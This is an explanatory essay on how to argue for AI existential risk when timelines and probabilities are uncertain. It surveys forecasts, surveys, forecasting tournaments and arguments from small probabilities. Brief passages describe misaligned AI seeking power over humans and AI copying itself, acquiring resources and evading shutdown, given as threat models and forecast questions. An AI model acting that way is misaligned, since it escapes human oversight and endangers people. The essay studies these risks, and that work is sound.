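# How to argue for AI risk under uncertainty about timelines and probabilities

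## The claims being argued and the words used for them

Some researchers, company executives and campaigners think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or something close to it, and they want governments, companies and donors to prepare before dangerous systems exist. They make two main arguments. Some say that nobody knows when such systems will come or how dangerous they will be, and that even a modest chance of such a large loss is reason enough to start work. Others name a likely date, usually a near one, and argue that preparation is urgent. People on both sides of the debate often treat claims that need separate evidence as interchangeable.

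Five claims in particular tend to travel together:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is possible.
2. It will come at some point.
3. It will come by a given date, say 2030.
4. It would carry a serious risk of catastrophe.
5. Work done now can lower that risk.

An economist might think it silly to predict advanced AI by 2030 but still expect machines to do most paid work by the end of the century. The same economist might see a one in ten chance that humans lose control of those machines, and want researchers to start on the problem now because such research is slow. This economist rejects only the date, so an uneventful 2030 would not contradict any of these beliefs.

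The physicist Leo Szilard was in much the same position in 1939, when he warned the US government about nuclear weapons six years before the first test and could not have named the year. The comparison comes from If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are sure that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal and who decline to guess its date. (Szilard is a flattering choice, of course. People have also foreseen technologies that never came.)

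Critics also differ over which claim they reject. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng once compared working to stop evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, because the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far off for anyone to work on it productively. He was questioning when such AI might arrive, and therefore whether present work is useful, but not whether such AI is possible. Karnofsky (2016) quoted the remark in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while reviewing what experts had said about when such AI might arrive. The essay accompanied a plan by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky accepted that Ng might be right about some forms of AI, but had found no systematic argument for the view.

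### Doubt about timing and doubt about danger

A person can be unsure when transformative AI will come, how badly it would go, or both. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 exercise that separates these questions. Eleven people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), spent eight weeks reading and discussing the subject. The two groups gave almost the same probability that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms human cognition in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave it 90% and the median worried participant 88%. But by the end, the sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried group put it at 20%.

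The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, suspects that this pattern is common. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she argues that many people who are relaxed about the risk now expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly. Some apparent disagreement about danger is therefore disagreement about when, after it is built, powerful AI will start to remake the world. The study had only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed, so it can't establish how common each combination of views is, but it does show that thoughtful people hold them.

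Another reason to keep the doubts separate is that different combinations of them can give the same overall probability. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is the chance that the technology arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it leads to catastrophe by that date. If one person is certain of arrival and puts the danger at 10%, while another gives arrival a 20% chance and puts the danger at 50%, both end up at 10%. News of faster progress could raise the second person's figure to as much as 50%, but it should leave the first person's unchanged.

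Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the matter more finely. Its argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070: people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a bearable cost; they will have strong incentives to do so; agents with the intended aims will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; this will grow until humanity has lost power altogether; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith attached a rough probability to each premise and arrived at about 5% overall. (Six premises at 60% apiece, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, would come to a little under 5%, which gives a feel for how quickly such products shrink.)

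*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the same six premises without a date. Removing the 2070 deadline doesn't change the reasoning about danger, and it cannot make the conclusion less probable, because any catastrophe that happens by 2070 also happens at some time.

### The vocabulary of forecasts

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. In 2016, Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could only read papers and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies the term to the point at which AI causes changes to civilisation. The markers he offers are that AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that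 it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart, so a forecast of "transformative AI" is unclear unless the forecaster says which one it refers to.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) refers to AI with the ability to match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The same system could keep a firm's accounts, learn contract law, and plan laboratory experiments. Definitions differ. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task" humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly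 because it holds that human cognition is not itself general.

The disagreement affects claims about whether AGI has arrived and when it will. In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Cotra adds that people with the very shortest forecasts tend to be forecasting something milder. Ord still finds the word useful, and compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can rope themselves together before they reach the cloud without agreeing on exactly where it begins, although the idea helps them less once they are inside it. The case for worry also doesn't depend on AGI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points to more immediate threats that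 should worry even people who doubt AGI will come.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive, properly given as a spread of probability over many years. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The *80% interval* runs from the year by which the chance reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%, leaving a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one or none. Ord's timeline for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years away to a hundred. Quoting only the median would hide how uncertain Ord is. In a later interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord kept the median at 2038 and would not rule out arrival within nine months.

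*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It includes a future in which people survive forever under machines they cannot remove, but not a terrible war from which civilisation recovers. *P(doom)* is a half-joking name for one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People seldom state the time limit or which outcomes they include, so the same views on AI risk can be reported as very different numbers. The sceptics recruited by Rosenberg and colleagues gave 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major falls in population and very low well-being, they gave 30%, not far from the worried group's 40%.

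*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Ord uses it to decide whether writing another book makes sense. A book takes about five years to have its effect, and Ord sees roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. If the book is worthless in that case and worth its full value *V* otherwise, its expected value is 0.8 × *V* + 0.2 × 0, or 80% of *V*.

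*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. A single surprise is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July, but about one in 43 events given that probability should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be alive to record it.

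### Two ways of making the case

An example of the *uncertainty framing* is "Nobody knows when transformative AI will come or how it will turn out, but the chance of disaster is too high to ignore, so safety research should start now." A *dated prediction* would be "Human-level AI will be here by 2028, so we have two years to get ready."

The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a simple version of the uncertainty framing in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is just a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it. In his view, nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives in the next five years. He also argues that the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. His first premise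 is bold, and an argument of this kind can be tentative about the date but confident about its other claims. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in that direction, saying that they don't know the date but are nearly certain of the danger.

In a discussion titled *The basic argument for AI safety*, one critic objected that superintelligence could come in any of a great many decades, so the chance of it coming in any particular decade is very small. That would be a fair starting point for someone who knew nothing about the state of the technology. But it gives the 2020s the same chance as the 1820s, and the two sides disagree about whether recent progress makes this decade special.

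On the other side, Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. News coverage can also turn a speaker's less definite claim into a prediction of a specific date. Many outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise forecast, though it was meant as an illustration. When Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI could be two to three years away, Tom's Guide ran the headline *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which keeps the "could" but leaves out 2029.

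An argument can include a number without being a dated prediction. In a 2016 essay, an early case of the uncertainty framing, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and called a figure of at least 1% highly robust. Legg gives "minimal" AGI a 50% chance by 2028, so he names a year but allows an even chance that it will not arrive by then. A better test is whether the argument would still hold if the year passed and nothing happened. An appeal that rests on having two years to prepare would fail this test, though Karnofsky's argument would pass it.

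### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

When Karnofsky wrote, claiming a 10% chance within 20 years required a long defence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled that period in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*). She writes that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that preparing for it could take just as long. People with "long timelines" answered that nothing suggested such AI would come within the next 30 years, and that bias, surveillance and poor working conditions deserved the attention instead. Toner thinks this was a sensible debate, whoever was right.

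These labels have since changed meaning. Many people still described as having long timelines now say 10 or 20 years, a span that used to mark someone as an alarmist. Ord gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. This shift greatly helps the uncertainty framing. Its defenders once had to establish a modest chance of advanced AI within two decades, but now their opponents often accept that premise already.

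A reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had shortened only among people in tech circles. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and the physicists laughed and said it would not happen in their lifetimes. One anecdote from 2025 is weak evidence about physicists, but it is a good reason not to assume that an audience shares the views of AI forecasters.

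### What to ask of any such argument

An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were. People draw invalid conclusions from uncertainty in both directions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "nobody knows when it will come" does not imply that it is far away. It does not imply that it is close either, and Karnofsky warned that failing to prove a probability very low is no reason to call it reasonably high.

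A valid argument can still be inaccurate if it starts from false premises or badly calibrated numbers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had mostly expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. This counts against assuming that bold forecasts are hype, but it concerns the speed of progress and isn't direct evidence about whether the results will be dangerous.

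An accurate argument can fail to persuade, and speakers may choose words for their effect. Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. The online essay *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* advises people who warn about AGI to argue from the near term, because most of their listeners give little weight to the distant future. Theoretical arguments mostly failed to persuade the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. They spent a median of 80 hours on the study, and their estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. They did expect to change their minds if AI systems showed dangerous abilities in the real world.

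## How wide and how changeable the forecasts are

Anyone who argues for AI risk, whether from uncertainty or from a specific date, relies on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and estimates of how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Informed people differ enormously on both, and many have changed their arrival forecasts more than once since 2023.

### The case for a broad timeline

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years instead of choosing between short and long timelines. One reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone who gives a narrow range has to assume that hardly any of these people see the matter more clearly than they do, although between equals the other person should see it more clearly about half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields and use rules of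 thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

Ord's other reason is that the experts' own forecasts are already wide. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a good deal, and all three rose to an early peak and then declined slowly. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average them. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 and another gives 10%, an equally weighted average gives 35%, which is high enough to take seriously but not to rely on.

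The argument from disagreement is weaker for anyone with good reason to think that one camp forecasts better than the other. It is also weaker if people are forecasting different things under the same name, as many of them are. A forecaster who allows for anything between next year and the next century will seldom be proved wrong, so a broad range alone doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate.

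### What the peak, the median and the interval leave out

Ord reports Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The single most likely year (the *mode*) is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. A listener told only the most likely year might assume the chance was much higher.

This happens because the curve is skewed. Arrival can't come earlier than now but could come a very long time from now, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then thins out. The median, 2030, is later than the peak. In 2026 it was four years away, and Ord expects almost everyone to hear "four years" as three to five. The single number hides a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years. The average date would be no better, because it depends mostly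 on the far end of the tail, and there is no average date if the forecaster allows any chance of "never".

The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, but those years are not equally likely. Ord divides the probability by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. So 63% of the probability comes before January 2033, in roughly the first quarter of the interval. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

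Ord imagines explaining all this to a clever policymaker, who replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen and it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this reply slightly undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "four years".

Ord's own curve has the same shape but is more stretched out, with a median of 2038 and an interval of three to a hundred years. About 40% of the probability falls in the nine years from 2029 to 2038 and another 40% in the 88 years after that, so a typical year in the first period is about ten times as likely as one in the second. Someone with this curve can truthfully say that the world might be transformed within a few years, and also that 10 or 20 years is more likely than a few. Ord suspects that in many arguments about timelines, one person is making the first claim and the other is making the second.

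### A year of revisions

Kokotajlo's forecasts changed a lot in 2026. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that his team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, instead of 2027 as in their scenario, and expected superintelligence around 2034. It quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario.

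By April the forecast dates were getting earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Part of the change came from new measurements suggesting that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo had assumed five and a half. The rest came from Kokotajlo's judgement, after seeing a new Claude model, that an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person one year rather than three.

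The forecasts then jumped much further on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is the group's name for the top-expert threshold Ord describes, so the two forecasts are close to comparable. The probability rose from 27% by 2028 to perhaps an even chance before 2028 begins.

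The forecasts are not quite comparable, because the question changed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced that the group's forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had previously been unclear about this, and some of them had been assuming different things. The November figures therefore leave out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow development down.

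The biggest reason for the jump was a report by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from the AI's own help with research. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, two years of progress at the earlier pace would take about 18 months, and at 3 it would take eight months. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outside forecasters are largely trusting METR's judgment.

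Thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that these forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI can only manage much shorter tasks in messy real work, and at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released the same detail, while METR's evidence comes from Anthropic alone, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

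Other people's forecasts have shifted in much the same way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named people's forecasts, which moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Everyone in it who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Changing a forecast often is fine in itself, but changing it in a predictable direction would be a mistake, because a forecaster who expects to move to an earlier date next month should do so now.

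These swings are some evidence for Ord's advice. The central dates in Kokotajlo's sequence, from 2027 to 2034, all fall inside the interval he gave Ord's readers. Someone who had quoted that interval would have had less to retract than someone who had quoted the median. But a broad forecast doesn't rule out surprises. Thezvi notes that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that progress would speed up the way it did.

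### One name for several kinds of machine

Forecasters disagree partly about what counts as AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg distinguishes "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full" AGI, which can also do things like devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so citing his forecast without saying which kind he means can misstate his view by as much as six years.

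The most demanding definition of AGI in recent surveys comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale and must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, assuming it happens by then, a median date of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. News reports tend to quote the 2050 date without that condition. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds by the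 late 2050s, though this is a rough calculation because each answer is a median across different people.

Other well-known forecasters have also changed their forecasts recently. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has narrowed his forecast to two to three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person had been 2032, but he wrote in a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he had changed his mind. A major reason was AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil still expected a longer wait. Legg's newest figure comes from a November report on the news site Digg.

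| Forecaster, 2026 | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best humans without AI | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Legg, November | "Minimal" AGI, able to do what most people typically can | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
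| Patel, November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040, with about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

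But differing definitions can't explain the whole spread. The panel's experts were forecasting when AI would be better than most professionals, which is a lower standard of skill than Patel's, yet their date was about 20 years later than Patel's. The requirements about price and general agreement would explain some delay, but hardly two decades. (The panel also answered six months before METR's report.) Hassabis and Legg work at the same company, yet Hassabis expects something close to Legg's *full* AGI at about the time Legg expects the minimal kind.

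### Estimates of catastrophe

People disagree even more about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one AI safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

The best-known survey is the one the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and roughly 40% gave more than 10%. That survey is now three years old, which is a long time in AI research. Field's survey is newer but much smaller, with 111 replies from 1,090 people emailed, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical researchers should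 be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. AGI here meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These percentages could be well off for AI researchers as a whole, because about nine in ten people did not reply and some of the sample came from a fellowship for AI safety researchers.

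Individual estimates are even harder to compare. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. That is more alarming than a 10% P(doom) with no time limit, because extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe and a decade is a much shorter period than most surveys use. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 70% among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had chosen to attend, and they were asked what would happen if AI development continued unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% to that question and give a far lower figure for what will actually happen.

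### A tournament that changed few minds

The most careful attempt to compare such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then discussed and revised them in teams over four stages. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

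The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results and defines a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

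The gap was widest on AI, where the specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. There are reasons to doubt both groups. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but only over periods of up to two years and mostly on politics and economics. The experts know the subject, but 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the tournament's 38 near-term questions. Both groups made their forecasts just before ChatGPT was released.

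Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, discussion had done almost nothing to close the gap between the two sides. Some participants blamed the format. One described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and feedback that took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the question.

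The organisers therefore ran their 2023 exercise with both worried participants and sceptics, partly to find out whether better conversation would help. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that it didn't help, and that participants hardly converged even though they came to understand each other's arguments.

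The groups began about 25 percentage points apart, and the best single question that events could settle by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. One such question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their estimate.

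Karger thinks the evidence points to disagreements about the longer run and about how fragile the world is in general. This fits the tournament's results, where people who rated the risk from AI as high tended to rate the risks from nuclear war and pandemics as high too. If Karger is right, a better argument about AI specifically may not change many forecasters' minds.

### How the question changes the answer

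All these figures also depend on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although occupations are made up of tasks and the two dates should be close. Estimates of the danger were also inconsistent. The median was 10% when the question mentioned only catastrophes that come from humans failing to control AI, and 5% when it covered catastrophes from AI of any kind, although the broader category includes the narrower one.

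The most dramatic example comes from the tournament's organisers, who also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and extinction caused by AI 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as a coin toss, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of death by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million, which is less likely than the newborn becoming president. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

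The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change caused the difference in answers. The examples may have acted as anchors, pulling people's guesses towards the numbers they contained. Percentages may pull guesses in the other direction, by nudging people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. It would therefore be unwise to quote either the 5% or the 1 in 15 million as what the public believes.

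Specialists may be influenced in the same way. The tournament's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that many others had treated Ord's older estimate of 10% as the "doomer" view and hadn't wanted to go above it. An employee of the institute, commenting personally, guessed that wording had affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A critic agreed but pointed out that the effect could still be large. If a change of format moved the AI specialists by a factor of only ten, their 3% would become 0.3%, a little below the superforecasters' estimate.

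## From a small probability to a reason for spending on safety

People who argue from uncertainty don't have to settle which of these estimates is right. Richard Chappell has tried to work out how little a person needs to believe to have a reason for working on safety now. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he addresses people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and asks which of these claims they reject:

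1. Superintelligence is a matter of time, nobody should assume that politics will prevent it, and there is at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, humans could slowly lose their influence over the world.
4. Society should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. Such a risk calls for urgent investigation and for spending on precautions.

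Anyone who accepts all four claims should accept that AI risk deserves research and precautions now, though Chappell leaves open which precautions to take. He complains that philosophers who dismiss AI risk rarely make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or that people should ignore it even if it isn't.

The 1% in this argument is the chance of building something humanity might not survive, not the chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving soon, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, puts the near-term risk of catastrophe at 0.1%. Chappell would still call that credible. Whether a 0.1% risk justifies spending depends on how much is spent and what it buys.

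### Burden of proof, neglect and tractability

An AI researcher replied that Chappell had the burden of proof backwards. Superintelligence would be the most extreme progress imaginable, so anyone who expects it soon should have extraordinary evidence. The researcher argued that language models can't work out which abilities they lack and set about learning them, so progress with language models is no sign that superintelligence is close. People already had exaggerated ideas about computing in 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against overestimating what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do, a century before the first general-purpose digital computer.

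Chappell answered that Lovelace's contemporaries should have thought rapid progress more likely in their own time than in an average decade, even if they were 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. Showing that something has more than a 1% chance of happening takes far less evidence than showing that it will happen. He also thought no one could credibly deny that the present would rank among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence.

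Another reader tried to put a number on this, starting from a guess that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century. Spread evenly, that gives 2.5% per decade. The reader divided this by five, in case the early decades are less likely, and still thought the resulting 0.5% was worth worrying about. Forecasts have since risen well above that guess. Even the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose timelines were among the longest in 2026, gave answers implying about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AGI on their definition falls short of superintelligence, but a sceptic who wants to keep the ten-year chance of superintelligence below 1% now has to explain why getting from one to the other would be so hard.

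A third participant objected to relying on what clever people believe, pointing out that about 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including many professors and scientists, and that the stakes there are also large. The reply was that AGI, unlike the supernatural, breaks no known law of physics, and that rich and technically strong companies are trying to build it. This seems right to me, but it shows only that the possibility deserves attention.

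The worse the possible outcome, the less evidence a warning needs before it should be taken seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had advised against launching it. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to cite, and NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. The comparison works best for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as postponing a launch or funding research. Giving up a technology could be a large sacrifice.

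The AI researcher had two further objections, which would stand even if the chance of superintelligence within a decade were 1%. Effective altruists usually judge a cause by how important, neglected and tractable it is, where tractable means that extra work would do a lot of good. The researcher thought AI risk wasn't neglected, because AI companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously and spend heavily on it. One reader replied that donors looking for the best use of their money face a different question from a society deciding whether to spend anything. This reader gives to animal welfare instead of AI safety, but thinks society should put some resources into the risk of AGI arriving within ten years. Chappell's conclusion depends only on the claim about society, and it doesn't show that current spending is too low.

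The tractability objection is harder to answer. The researcher wrote that nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist, so most safety research goes into sidetracks, and governments don't know what they would be regulating. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. One possible answer is that researchers can study early versions of the problem. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a model trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When experimenters moved the coin, the model still played competently but headed for the right-hand end, so it had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. Nobody knows how well lessons from such systems will carry over to far more capable ones. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate, but a weaker reason to pay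 for precautions that may not work.

### Leaving the date out

Much of this dispute is about timing, but one version of the argument doesn't depend on it. Its premises are that people will probably build superintelligence eventually, that nobody yet knows how to make it safe, and that the danger is much the same whether it comes in five years or fifty. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can accept every step, and a long slump in AI progress wouldn't refute the argument.

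In exchange, its defenders have to rely more on the claim that superintelligence is coming at all. Chappell himself thinks that if nobody builds it within a century of the recent burst of progress, it is more likely to be impossible. The defenders also lose the simplest reason to start the work now rather than in 20 years, so they need another, such as that research is slow.

The date also matters to governments because US agencies discount future benefits. Shulman and Thornley report that the official guidance is to try annual rates of 3% and 7%. A $1 benefit that arrives in 50 years is worth about 23 cents today at 3%, and about 3 cents at 7%. An official who uses these rates will give less weight to preventing a catastrophe in 2076 than to preventing one in 2031, though a philosopher might reject such rates for human lives.

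### What if the estimate itself is wrong?

Another of Chappell's readers put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, and thought that too low to call for urgent action. With an estimate that small, it is worth asking how likely the reasoning behind it is to contain a mistake. Philosophers use the term "higher-order uncertainty" for doubt about whether the model or argument that produced a probability is right.

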